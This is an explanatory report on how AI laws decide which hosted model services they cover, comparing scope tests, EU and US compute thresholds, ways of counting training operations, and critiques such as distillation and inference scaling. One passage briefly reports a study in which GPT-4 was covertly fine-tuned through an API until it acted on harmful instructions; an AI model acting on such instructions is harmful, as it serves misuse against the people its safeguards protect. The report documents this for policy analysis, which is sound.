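# Which hosted AI services fall under compute, licensing and registration rules

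## What a rule must decide before it applies to an AI service

Governments have begun to put duties on the companies that build and run advanced AI models. Depending on the rule, a company may have to tell an authority about a new model, register it, get permission for it or report accidents. Each rule needs a scope, the part of the text that defines what and whom it covers. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) divides scope into what a rule regulates, who must obey it, and where and when it applies.

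For AI, the "what" has proved hard to define. Schuett reviewed definitions of AI from computer scientists, legal scholars and governments, and judged them so broad that they include game-playing programs. Some were also too narrow. Defining AI as a machine that achieves its goals, for example, would exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably detect pedestrians. He advised lawmakers not to use the term "AI" to set the scope of a rule.

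A hosted model service lets people use an AI model that runs on someone else's computers. They reach it through an app, such as a chatbot, or through a programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. The same model can power thousands of products with other names, so a lawmaker has to decide whether to regulate the model, the hosted service or the products.

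### From training run to application

A hypothetical website helps tenants write to their landlords. A tenant describes a broken boiler and gets back a firm, polite letter. The company that sells the service did not build the model that writes the letters, and it probably does not own the computers the model runs on.

The product starts with a training run, the long computation that produces a model. Chips process a huge body of data and adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts that data well. A developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta designs the run, and may rent the computing power from a cloud provider and get some of the data from a supplier. The result is a set of files containing the weights, and anyone who has those files and enough computing power can run the model. The developer usually then fine-tunes the model, which means training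 it further on a smaller set of data, for instance so that it refuses requests for help with weapons.

Some developers then publish the weights, while others keep them and sell access. If they sell access, someone has to host the model, which means loading the weights onto servers and keeping those servers answering requests. Users reach the hosted model through a chat app or through the API, which takes requests from another company's software. The host can be a different company from the developer. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) counts Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Azure among the hosting providers, so several services may run the same weights.

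The owner of the tenants' website opens an account with a host, writes standing instructions for the model ("you help tenants; be courteous; cite the lease"), connects a database of housing law and may pay to have the model fine-tuned on good letters. A company that changes another's model in this way is a downstream modifier. There are many of them. Williams and colleagues report that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which permits such changes, grew from more than 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. Their definition of a downstream modifier excludes companies further downstream that use the model unchanged.

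One company can also have several roles in the chain. OpenAI trains models, sells access to them and runs a store for applications that other people build on them.

The law has to fit its own roles to this arrangement. The EU AI Act, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) sets out, distinguishes providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems (usually narrower applications with a set purpose) and deployers, who use a system under their own authority. In the example, these would be the model's developer, the website's owner and, say, a housing charity whose staff use the website with clients. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) contrasts this with older, single-purpose AI, where developer and deployer often built the system together and could both foresee what might go wrong. The developer of a general-purpose model is far removed from the eventual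 harm.

Knowledge and control are also divided among different parties. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that the people who use a system know best what they want from it but may not know about failures found earlier in the supply chain, and no single party controls the whole chain. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) therefore holds that recording a downstream company as the owner of a system does not by itself make that company responsible for layers it cannot control. For example, the operator of the tenants' website cannot inspect the model's weights, and the model's developer probably does not know about the boiler.

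### Four kinds of duty

Registration and licensing differ in what a company must do, and above all in whether it must wait for approval. People often use both terms loosely for official oversight.

| Duty | What the company must do | May it operate before the authority answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Tell the authority about a model or an activity, usually before it begins | Yes, once it has sent the notice, unless the rule sets a waiting period |
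| Registration | Enter set particulars on an official list and keep them current | Usually yes, once it has filed; the authority checks that the entry is complete |
| Licensing | Apply, and show that it meets the conditions | No |
| Reporting | Send information at intervals, or after an event such as an accident | Yes; it is normally operating already |

If an official can refuse to register a company because its service looks unsafe, the register works as a licence, whatever the statute calls it.

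Duties can also become stricter over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) starts from a requirement that companies notify the government before they train a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced models. Belfield suggests that as the risks grow, the notice could become a risk assessment that the company must file before training, and eventually pre-approval like that required for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. Similarly, a duty to share safety test results could grow into a power to refuse release. Belfield wrote while US Executive Order 14110 on AI was in force, but the US government has since rescinded it, so his sequence is best read as a proposal for how a regime could work.

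Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) say in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that a system for reporting accidents must specify which events count, what information to send, who must report, who may report voluntarily, and who receives the reports. They would start with a short list of harms, because broad criteria in other fields have sometimes brought in so many reports that the useful ones were hard to find.

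The harm from a mistake about scope depends on the kind of duty a rule imposes. A company covered by accident has to fill in an unnecessary form under a notification rule, but under a licensing rule it has to stay off the market until the regulator responds.

### The five parts of a scope test

Much of the policy debate concerns thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and places whoever exceeds it under more scrutiny. Under US law, for example, banks with $250 billion in total assets face closer supervision. The training-compute figures in several AI laws have the same form.

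A number alone does not make a workable test, though. Consider an invented clause: "This Act applies to a hosted model service if the AI Office finds, on 1 January of any year, that more than five million residents used it in the previous month." It contains five separate choices:

- the object tested, here a service (it could have been a model or a company);
- the property, here the number of residents who use it;
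- the cut-off, five million;
- who decides, the AI Office;
- when, once a year on a fixed date.

Changing any one of these decisions changes who the rule covers. If the rule applies to companies as a whole, it may cover a firm with ten services of one million users each, provided the users are mostly different people. If each company alone determines whether it is in scope, the rule may cover very few. Bommasani and colleagues draw that warning from earlier AI policy in New York, noting that this approach can result in widespread "null compliance" and that the policy may fail.

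They see four natural families of properties that a lawmaker can use: the developer's characteristics (its headcount, for example), the cost of making the model, the model's performance in tests, and its impact, such as how many people use it. By default, they advise choosing the property that matches the purpose of the rule. A rule meant to spare start-ups might use revenue, and one aimed at misuse might use test results for the dangerous skill in question.

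Timing also limits the choice of criterion. A developer can estimate training compute before the run starts, but it can test the model only once it exists and count users only after launch. A licence to begin training therefore cannot depend on the number of users, even if that number is a good measure of public impact. Similarly, a duty about the handling of training data does little good if the company finds out only after launch that the duty applies.

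Outsiders can check some properties more easily than others. They may be able to repeat a safety test, but they need some view into the data centre to verify training compute, and they may be unable to observe the size of the training data.

### Kinds of test

Scope tests also differ in which properties of a system they use. Schuett distinguishes how a system is made, what it is used for and what it can do, and most proposals use one or more of these. The statutes below are invented.

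A *definitional test* uses measurable attributes fixed in advance to decide whether a rule applies. For example, an Act might apply to every model with more than 500 billion weights. The number of weights alone would then determine whether a model is covered, regardless of how it is used.

Under a *functional test*, whether a rule applies depends on what the service does or what people use it for, regardless of what it is built from. An example is "This Act applies to every service that people use to obtain help with a legal dispute." This rule covers the tenants' website, even if a tiny model writes its letters.

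A *resemblance test* is a functional test that compares a service with an existing regulated trade or service. An Act might, for example, apply to "every service that does for its users substantially what a solicitor does." Somebody then has to judge how much likeness is enough. A service that writes letters to landlords does something a solicitor does, but a solicitor also gives advice, appears in court and owes duties to the client.

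A *capability test* depends on what a model can do when tested. For example, a rule might read, "This Act applies to every model that, in the AI Office's tests, breaks into a protected computer network without human help." If the model behind the tenants' website can do this, the Act applies to it, even though people have only used the website for letters about boilers.

Schuett compared his three categories against a list of requirements for legal definitions, including precision and practicability. Definitions by technical method and by capability were precise but covered harmless systems. Definitions by application covered fewer of them, since lawmakers often want to reduce the risks of one particular use. All three left gaps. He preferred to combine them, for example in a rule for facial recognition (a use) by the police and similar bodies, built with one named machine-learning method.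 That works well for a product with one purpose. But he expected application to be a less useful basis for defining a system whose main feature is its generality, and hosted chatbots already have much of that problem.

In *You Might Be a Robot*, Casey and Lemley (2019) doubt that a right definition exists for technologies that change this fast. They want laws to regulate behaviour wherever possible, and courts to identify robots case by case where the law must single them out. Legal theorists have long disagreed about whether case-by-case judgment is better than a fixed rule, and the answer depends on how fixed rules go wrong.

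### How a scope test misses

A speed limit, for example, is meant to prevent dangerous driving, but it uses speed as a stand-in for danger because speed is easier to measure from the roadside. Suppose the limit is 55 miles an hour. A careful driver doing 60 on a straight, dry, empty road breaks the limit while endangering hardly anyone. Lawyers call the rule over-inclusive because it covers driving it was not meant to prevent. Another driver doing 50 in thick fog may be far more dangerous, yet stays within the limit. In that case the rule is under-inclusive because it misses driving it was meant to prevent.

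Schauer (1991) argues in *Rules and the Rule of Law* that this comes with having rules at all. A rule is a generalisation that officials apply even when it gives the wrong result in a particular case. A police officer enforcing a speed limit may measure a car's speed, but may not decide which speed is unlawful or when to excuse a driver for exceeding the limit. An officer told only to "ensure safe driving" could let a careful driver go and stop one driving in fog, and both drivers would then depend on the officer's judgement.

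Schauer observes that an official who exempts a harmless case seems to claim less power than one who stretches a rule to cover something outside its words, though he adds that this impression depends on a view about which official mistakes are worse. On that view, an AI authority would find it easier to correct a rule that covers a harmless service, by exempting that service, than to extend a rule to a dangerous service that falls just below its threshold.

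Drafters of technology laws easily make definitions too broad or too narrow. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* (2026), which comments on a US bill about humanoid robots, warns that loose wording meant for warehouse machines can also cover robot vacuum cleaners, while a definition that requires legs excludes a wheeled machine with the same weaknesses.

### The service behind the name

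A hosted service can change between one measurement and the next. Downloaded model weights stay the same until the owner of the machine replaces them, but requests to a hosted model go to the host's servers, and the host controls what runs there. The host can put a different model behind the same product name overnight, connect the model to a web browser, or loosen the filter that blocks dangerous answers. Users don't install anything and may not notice the change. A website built on the model also changes, without any action by its owner, unless the host offers a fixed version and the owner has chosen it.

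Such changes can be large even when the weights stay the same. Williams and colleagues list several techniques of this kind: better instructions, software that lets several copies of a model share a task (often called scaffolding), and methods that generate many answers and pick the best. Davidson and others, whom they cite, studied similar techniques along with fine-tuning. Most of the techniques improved test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many by more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A gain on these benchmarks need not mean an equal gain in risk. Williams and colleagues focus on downstream companies, but they note that a developer can also modify its own model after training.

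Customers can also weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. In one study, researchers covertly fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 through an API until it acted on harmful instructions. Another study found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safety training.

This affects two of the five choices, the object and the time. A single test of a model's weights at the end of training cannot reflect later changes to the service, such as an added browser or a removed filter. A test of the service itself can detect these changes, but the rule must then specify how often to repeat the test and how much change makes a new service. That question is urgent under a licence, because a company that needs new approval for every change also needs it to repair a broken safeguard.

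## Training compute thresholds and how the operations are counted

A rule can avoid the problem of a changing service by instead counting the arithmetic used to produce the model behind it. Training consists almost entirely of multiplying and adding numbers. Each multiplication or addition of numbers with a decimal point is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of operations used to produce it. A compute threshold is a cut-off for that total.

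The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, while California, New York, Illinois and South Korea use 10^26, ten times as much. In the EU, exceeding the threshold creates a presumption that the developer can contest, and the authorities can also apply the rules to models below it. In the three American states, the threshold is part of the legal definition, so neither is possible.

### The European presumption

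The EU AI Act puts extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". They must evaluate these models, reduce the risks they pose, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that is hard to measure, Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP.

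In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission expects developers to estimate total training compute before a large run starts, since they have to reserve chips well in advance. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, give the figure to two significant digits and describe how it was calculated. The Commission can therefore receive a notice months before there is a model to test. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer still has to track its compute use in case the total crosses the threshold later.

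When it files its notice, the developer may argue that the model should be left out of the class. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its evidence would include actual or forecast benchmark scores. Safeguards do not support the argument, because the Commission considers that a model with high-impact capabilities still poses systemic risks after the developer has added protections. The duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition, even if the developer has filed an argument. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end only when it informs the developer.

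The Commission expects the bar for "most advanced" to rise as models improve, so what a developer has to disprove will change over time. The 10^25 FLOP threshold stays the same until it is amended. A developer who trains a model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP several years from now would still have to notify the Commission, but would probably have a good case that the model is far behind the leaders. The Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, which would help that developer.

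The Commission can also designate a powerful model that falls below the compute threshold if it decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the criteria the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters (the model's weights and a few similar numbers), the quality or size of the training data, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. Training compute is also a criterion, and the Commission may infer it from the cost, duration or energy use of the training. The provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the designation. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment but must give new reasons.

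The Commission can also designate a model whose developer crossed the threshold without notifying it. The duties then apply from the date of the crossing, and the developer may be fined. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026.

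### The 10^26 line in the United States and South Korea

US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report on "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these largely by capability, as broadly trained models that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A company planning a training run could hardly know whether the resulting model would meet that definition. The order therefore used a threshold of 10^26 training operations instead, until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions.

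The order also applied to large computing clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the cut-off as more than 10^20 operations a second and network links above 100 gigabits a second. A cluster with a peak speed of 10^20 operations a second would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days if it ran at 40% of that speed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept the threshold of 10^26 operations.

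California's SB 53 defines a frontier model without describing its capabilities. The definition covers any foundation model (roughly, one with broad training data and many possible uses) trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Capabilities matter only in a separate requirement that larger developers publish how they assess whether a frontier model could cause a catastrophe. The law covers a developer once it starts training such a model, even if it has not yet used that much compute but plans to. SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026.

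As signed by Governor Hochul in December 2025, New York's RAISE Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the compute also cost more than $100 million, according to Touma (2026) in *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act*. A separate clause addressed smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. California legislators had tried a similar cost condition in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, that bill also set a lower threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a model it already covered.

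If a law applies only above a certain training cost, cheaper computing can take a model out of its scope even when the number of operations stays the same. Performing 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours on chips that peak at 10^15 operations a second and run at 40% of that rate. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost $139 million and the law would cover the model. At $1.40, it would cost $97 million and the law would not cover it.

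In March 2026 the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced this test with a definition that follows California's almost word for word but has neither the cost condition nor the clause on imitation. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor Pritzker signed in July 2026, takes effect on the same day and uses the same definition of a frontier model. In the U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) also uses the same threshold.

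These definitions are easy to apply, but they don't take a model's capabilities into account. A developer whose model was trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations cannot avoid coverage by showing that it lacks dangerous capabilities, and officials cannot extend coverage to a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25, however capable it is. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the state's definition every year, but it can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass.

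For hosted services, the state laws apply mostly to the company that trained the model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only host, license or build on someone else's model are not frontier developers under New York's Act. The owner of the tenants' website would have no duties under the Act, even if a covered model wrote the letters.

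South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, places safety duties on operators of "high-performance AI". Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) gives the threshold as cumulative training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP, citing the ministry's legislative notice for the Act's enforcement decree. The law firm Baker Botts describes a draft safety notice that combines this threshold with risk-based criteria. If the final notice kept that combination, a Korean operator's system could meet the compute threshold and still not count as high-performance AI.

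### Two ways to estimate the total

A developer can estimate training compute from the design of the model or from the chips it uses. The European Commission accepts either method.

The design method rests on a rule of thumb for language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards to find out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more.

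A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is below the EU's threshold. The developer would cross it by training the same model on about 24 trillion tokens, and would need about 238 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations.

Because the formula multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, a small model can take more compute to train than a large one. In the Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, while one with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22. The formula assumes that every parameter is used for every token, so the full parameter count gives too high a result for models that use only some of their parameters for each token.

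The hardware method needs no knowledge of the model:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the utilisation, the share of that peak which the chips actually reach. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so U is well below 100%. Take 16,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP a second, which is close to the figure the Commission uses for Nvidia's H100, running for 60 days at 40% utilisation:

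16,000 × 5,184,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

This run ends at more than three times the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and a third of the American threshold of 10^26. It passes the EU's threshold on the nineteenth day. To reach the American one, the developer would have to run the same chips for about six months in total.

The two methods should give roughly the same result for the same training run, but neither is exact. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% of the reported estimate and expects developers to document their assumptions. With that margin, a developer could honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model whose true total was 1.04 × 10^25. The state laws' definitions don't include a formula or a margin of error.

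Chips can calculate faster with short, imprecise numbers than with long ones, so many developers use short numbers to save time. The Commission's guidelines count a low-precision floating-point operation the same as a high-precision one. American legislators went further and included integer operations, which use whole numbers, so a developer cannot avoid the American test by switching to integer arithmetic.

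### What goes into the total

Both formulas describe a single training run, but developers now do a good deal of work before and after the main run. They fine-tune the model and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts its weights towards the attempts that score well. They also generate synthetic data, which is training material written by another model or an earlier version of the same one. How much of this work counts towards the total depends on the law.

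| Computation | EU guidelines | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Counts | Counts |
| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the same developer | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts if the data are private, including samples that the developer throws away; does not count if they are public | No express rule |
| Merging existing models | The compute behind the merged weights counts | No express rule |
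| Exploratory research, and failed experiments with synthetic data | Does not count | No express rule |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Does not count | No express rule |
| Training a separate model that scores answers | Does not count | No express rule |

The European Commission's general principle is that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. A developer that generates 100 synthetic texts and trains on the best ten has to count the compute used to generate all 100, because it could not have picked the ten without producing the rest. If an experiment with synthetic data fails and the developer discards everything, that compute does not count, even if the engineers learned something from it, because none of the data went into the model.

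The guidelines do not expressly address a large training run that a developer abandons halfway. By the same reasoning, the compute from that run would not count if the developer started again from scratch. If the developer continued from the abandoned run's weights, the earlier compute would count under the Commission's rule on reusing weights.

The three state laws share a single sentence on how to count operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. This stops a developer from splitting one big run into several small ones and counting each separately.

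The states' wording does not make clear whether synthetic data counts. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on the main run, 10^25 on reinforcement learning and 1.5 × 10^25 on generating private synthetic text. The first two add up to 9 × 10^25, and the third brings the total to 1.05 × 10^26. The developer is over the American threshold only if generating the text was part of "the original training run", which a lawyer could argue either way. The states explicitly count reinforcement learning, but their wording does not settle whether that means only the adjustment of the weights or also the attempts that the model generates beforehand. The Commission's broader principle would count both.

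A hosted model could start below 10^25 operations and cross the line through updates while people are using it. This is because the Commission tells developers to keep track of compute throughout the model's life, and it treats later versions that the same provider develops from one main training run as the same model. But recital 111 of the EU Act, part of its explanatory preamble, refers to work that improves a model "prior to deployment", and a developer's lawyers might well cite it to argue that compute used after deployment doesn't count.

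### How many models cross each line

In July 2026, the legal news site Mondaq reported that "only a handful" of models exceeded 10^26 operations. It cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030 but did not name the analysts behind them, so these figures are rough indications at best. At least as many models must exceed the EU's lower threshold of 10^25.

South Korea's government seems to have counted differently. Slashdot's summary from the Act's launch in January 2026, *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*, reports that the government believed no current model met the Korean standard. Some models may have crossed the threshold between January and July. The government may also have relied on lower estimates, or the additional criteria may have excluded the models that were already over the threshold.

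The forecasts reflect rapid growth in training compute, which Ansari reports has doubled about every six months for the most advanced models. At that rate, compute grows tenfold, the gap between the European and American thresholds, in around 20 months. If 200 models pass 10^26 by 2030, many of them will probably be well behind the frontier. A fixed threshold would by then be a poor way to meet the aim California's legislators stated in SB 53, which was to follow the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it.

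The AI Act empowers the Commission to amend its compute threshold but has no formula for adjusting it automatically. The threshold is still 10^25 in the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and others to raise it to 10^26 and review it periodically.

Raising a threshold also has a drawback, since the rule stops covering models that regulators have been watching. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP does not become safer when a competitor trains one with ten times as much compute. Whether the rule should still cover it depends on the rule's purpose. If the purpose is to watch the newest and least understood models, the threshold should rise as frontier models use more compute. A rule aimed at a particular dangerous skill should keep its threshold near the amount of compute at which models acquire that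 skill, and might even have to lower it as training methods improve.

### Who checks the figure

Developers report their own compute totals. Ansari surveyed existing regimes and found no independent technical mechanism for checking that a reported total is accurate or that a developer has disclosed all its relevant training runs. This matters most when a reported total is just below a threshold, because the developer has some freedom in choosing a counting method and a reason to prefer one that gives a lower total.

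The EU requires developers above its threshold to report their training compute. California's transparency report must include details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute. A developer that believes it used 9 × 10^25 operations does not have to publish a report under SB 53, so the public has no figure to dispute. This is close to the "null compliance" that Bommasani and colleagues warned of where companies decide for themselves whether they are in scope.

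Authorities could still do some checks with existing records. Cloud companies log which chips a customer used and for how long, because they bill for them, and Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as deployable now. In the example above, the bill would show 16,000 chips for 60 days, or about 23 million chip-hours. Even at 100% utilisation, those chips could have performed at most 8.3 × 10^25 operations at the stated peak speed. An inspector could therefore rule out that the run crossed the American threshold without access to the developer's systems. The run would stay under the EU's threshold only if utilisation were below about 12%, and the inspector could fairly ask the developer to explain such a low figure.

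The method misses companies that own their data centres and so get no cloud bill. A company that divides its training among several providers leaves only part of the record with each. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but researchers have not systematically tested it against developers who disguise their work. Chips that reliably count their own operations would provide better evidence, but they need years of development.

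For now, self-reported compute works best when a model is clearly above or below the threshold. An official could easily tell a run of 10^23 operations from one of 10^26. A dispute over whether a model is at 0.95 or 1.05 × 10^26 would probably depend on the developer's own records and on what should be included in the count.

### Compute as a first filter

Despite these difficulties, lawmakers keep choosing compute because the figure is available before training begins, unlike test results or user numbers. This makes it a suitable trigger for a duty to notify before training, or to secure the weights against theft during training.

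A compute threshold is also easy to apply. The Commission favours a measure that combines a model's size and its data in one number that developers can calculate easily. The owner of the tenants' website can tell that it has never trained anything near 10^25 FLOP, and does not have to pay for a safety evaluation to prove it. A developer of mid-sized models can usually check whether it is below the threshold with a calculation like those above.

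Ansari gives further reasons, drawn from earlier work on compute governance. Large training runs are detectable because they need buildings full of chips and a great deal of electricity. Governments can restrict access to the chips and can express the amount of computing as a number. Training data and algorithms are much easier to copy or hide. California's legislators had similar qualities in mind when they instructed the Department of Technology, in the yearly review of SB 53, to favour definitions that developers can apply before training, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on the first two criteria. It could also meet the third, but at present outsiders mostly have to rely on what the developer reports.

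These advantages support using compute to decide which models deserve a closer look, but they are much weaker grounds for judging whether a model is dangerous. The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and Ansari doubts that the threshold cleanly separates high-risk models from the rest. Some error is tolerable if a second step follows. When the threshold catches a harmless model, the EU's rebuttal procedure can release it, although the developer will have lost some time and money by then. A licence that depended on compute alone would have no such second step.

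Models below the threshold are the harder problem because a regulator may never learn about them. The EU can designate such a model, but the Commission or its scientific panel must first notice it without a notification from the developer. The American states would need new legislation to cover it. Legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and that further laws may then be necessary. The case for a compute threshold is therefore strongest if dangerous capabilities appear first in the models with the largest training runs, and if regulators act on that early warning before smaller training runs can produce the same capabilities.

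## What training compute leaves out of a hosted service

The host of a service decides how long the model may reason, which tools it has, and whether hard questions go to another model. Critics of compute thresholds argue that these choices, together with better training methods, now matter so much that training compute is a poor guide to what a service can do.

Hooker (2024) made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calling the thresholds of the time "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She led the research arm of Cohere, which develops language models.

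*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends such thresholds on the grounds that models trained with more compute tend to make smaller prediction errors, a regularity known as a scaling law. Smaller errors tend to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. These relationships are loose, and Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, but they think it is good enough to pick out the models that deserve a closer look.

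So both sides accept that training compute is a crude measure. Their dispute depends on whether the factors it omits can let a model from a small training run overtake one from a much larger run. If that happens often, compute fails even as a filter.

### Better training methods

The first premise is that the same number of operations produces more capability every year. Hooker points to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights. Over two years, a growing number of models with more than 13 billion parameters scored below the best model under that size. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion. She attributes much of the gain to cleaner training data and better optimisation.

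These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem because they count parameters rather than training compute. Training a small model on far more text can offset much of the compute saved by its smaller size. The comparisons do show that size alone is a bad guide.

The compute needed for a given ability falls over time, but the rate is uncertain. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of an online essay, cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for the same performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, an ability that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^25 in about two and a half years. Image recognition may be a poor guide to language models, though. The same drop would take more than three years if the yearly gain were twofold, and about 20 months if it were fourfold.

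Heim and Koessler reply that the leading developers use the better methods too. For any given method, more compute still produces a more capable model, so the ranking of models changes less than their absolute capability. On this view, a fixed threshold of 10^25 corresponds to a different level of capability over time, but the largest training runs still produce the strongest models. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published by the news site Transformer, relied on the same pattern and observed that frontier language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. This is a good defense of a rule meant to identify frontier models, but not of one aimed at a particular dangerous skill.

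### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) concludes that distillation separates the abilities a company deploys from the original training run. The student can keep much of the teacher's performance even though its own training run is tiny.

Suppose a teacher with 500 billion parameters took 3 × 10^25 operations to train. It writes a trillion tokens of text, at about two operations per parameter for each token, which comes to 10^24. A student with 8 billion parameters then trains on that text, which takes another 4.8 × 10^22. The student's training compute could be any of three figures:

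| What the total includes | Student's training compute |
|---|---|
| The student's own run | 4.8 × 10^22 |
| That run and the writing of the text | About 1.05 × 10^24 |
| Both of these and the teacher's training | About 3.1 × 10^25 |

The largest figure is about 650 times the smallest. The EU's guidelines would add the compute used to write the text if the text is private. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* also count the compute used to train the teacher model, under a general rule that traces every computation that could have affected the result. The trace stops only where a person has significantly changed the input. This rule would be laborious to apply to text from the web, where people and models have both written a great deal.

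Counting the teacher's compute also makes the test over-inclusive. A student that learned only to write letters to landlords would still have a total of 3.1 × 10^25, as though it had all of its teacher's abilities. Leaving the teacher's compute out makes the test under-inclusive when the student has kept most of those abilities. Either way, the total doesn't measure how much the student learned.

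*Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, from the law firm Fenwick, notes that Article 51 of the EU AI Act also allows classification through indicators and benchmarks, so a strong student model can be in scope even if its total training compute is low. The American state laws have no such route, now that New York has dropped its clause on imitation.

### Reasoning at run time

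Running a finished model is called inference, and a host can use more or less compute for it. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or produce many answers from which software picks the best. Neither adds to the training compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra inference compute might make a model below a training-compute threshold as powerful as models above it, which "threatens to break this entire approach".

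As an illustration, Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass could take only 10^24 in one that compensates at run time. No experiment in the paper measures this trade-off. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* includes a chart from the ARC Prize, a reasoning benchmark, on which performance kept rising over a 10,000-fold increase in compute. But the paper adds that a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times its usual inference compute might be unable to use most of it. Getting past such plateaus takes substantial research.

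Heim and Koessler expected improvements made after the main training run to be incremental. They thought these were unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" several generations of larger training runs, partly because some of them work better on larger models. A host can also give the larger model the same inference time.

That reply holds when the reasoning budgets are equal, and hosted services often sell the same model at several levels of effort. A regulator may have to compare a small model that reasons for ten minutes with a large one that answers at once. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* therefore proposes a combined measure, which its text calls straightforward but imperfect:

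S = a × log(T) + b × log(I)

Suppose a model's score is a log₁₀(T) + b log₁₀(I), where T is training compute, I is inference compute per answer, and a and b are weights. With invented weights of a = 1 and b = 0.5, a model trained with 10^25 operations that uses 10^14 per answer scores 25 + 7 = 32. If it uses 10^18 per answer, it scores 25 + 9 = 34, the same as a model trained with 10^27 operations that uses 10^14 per answer.

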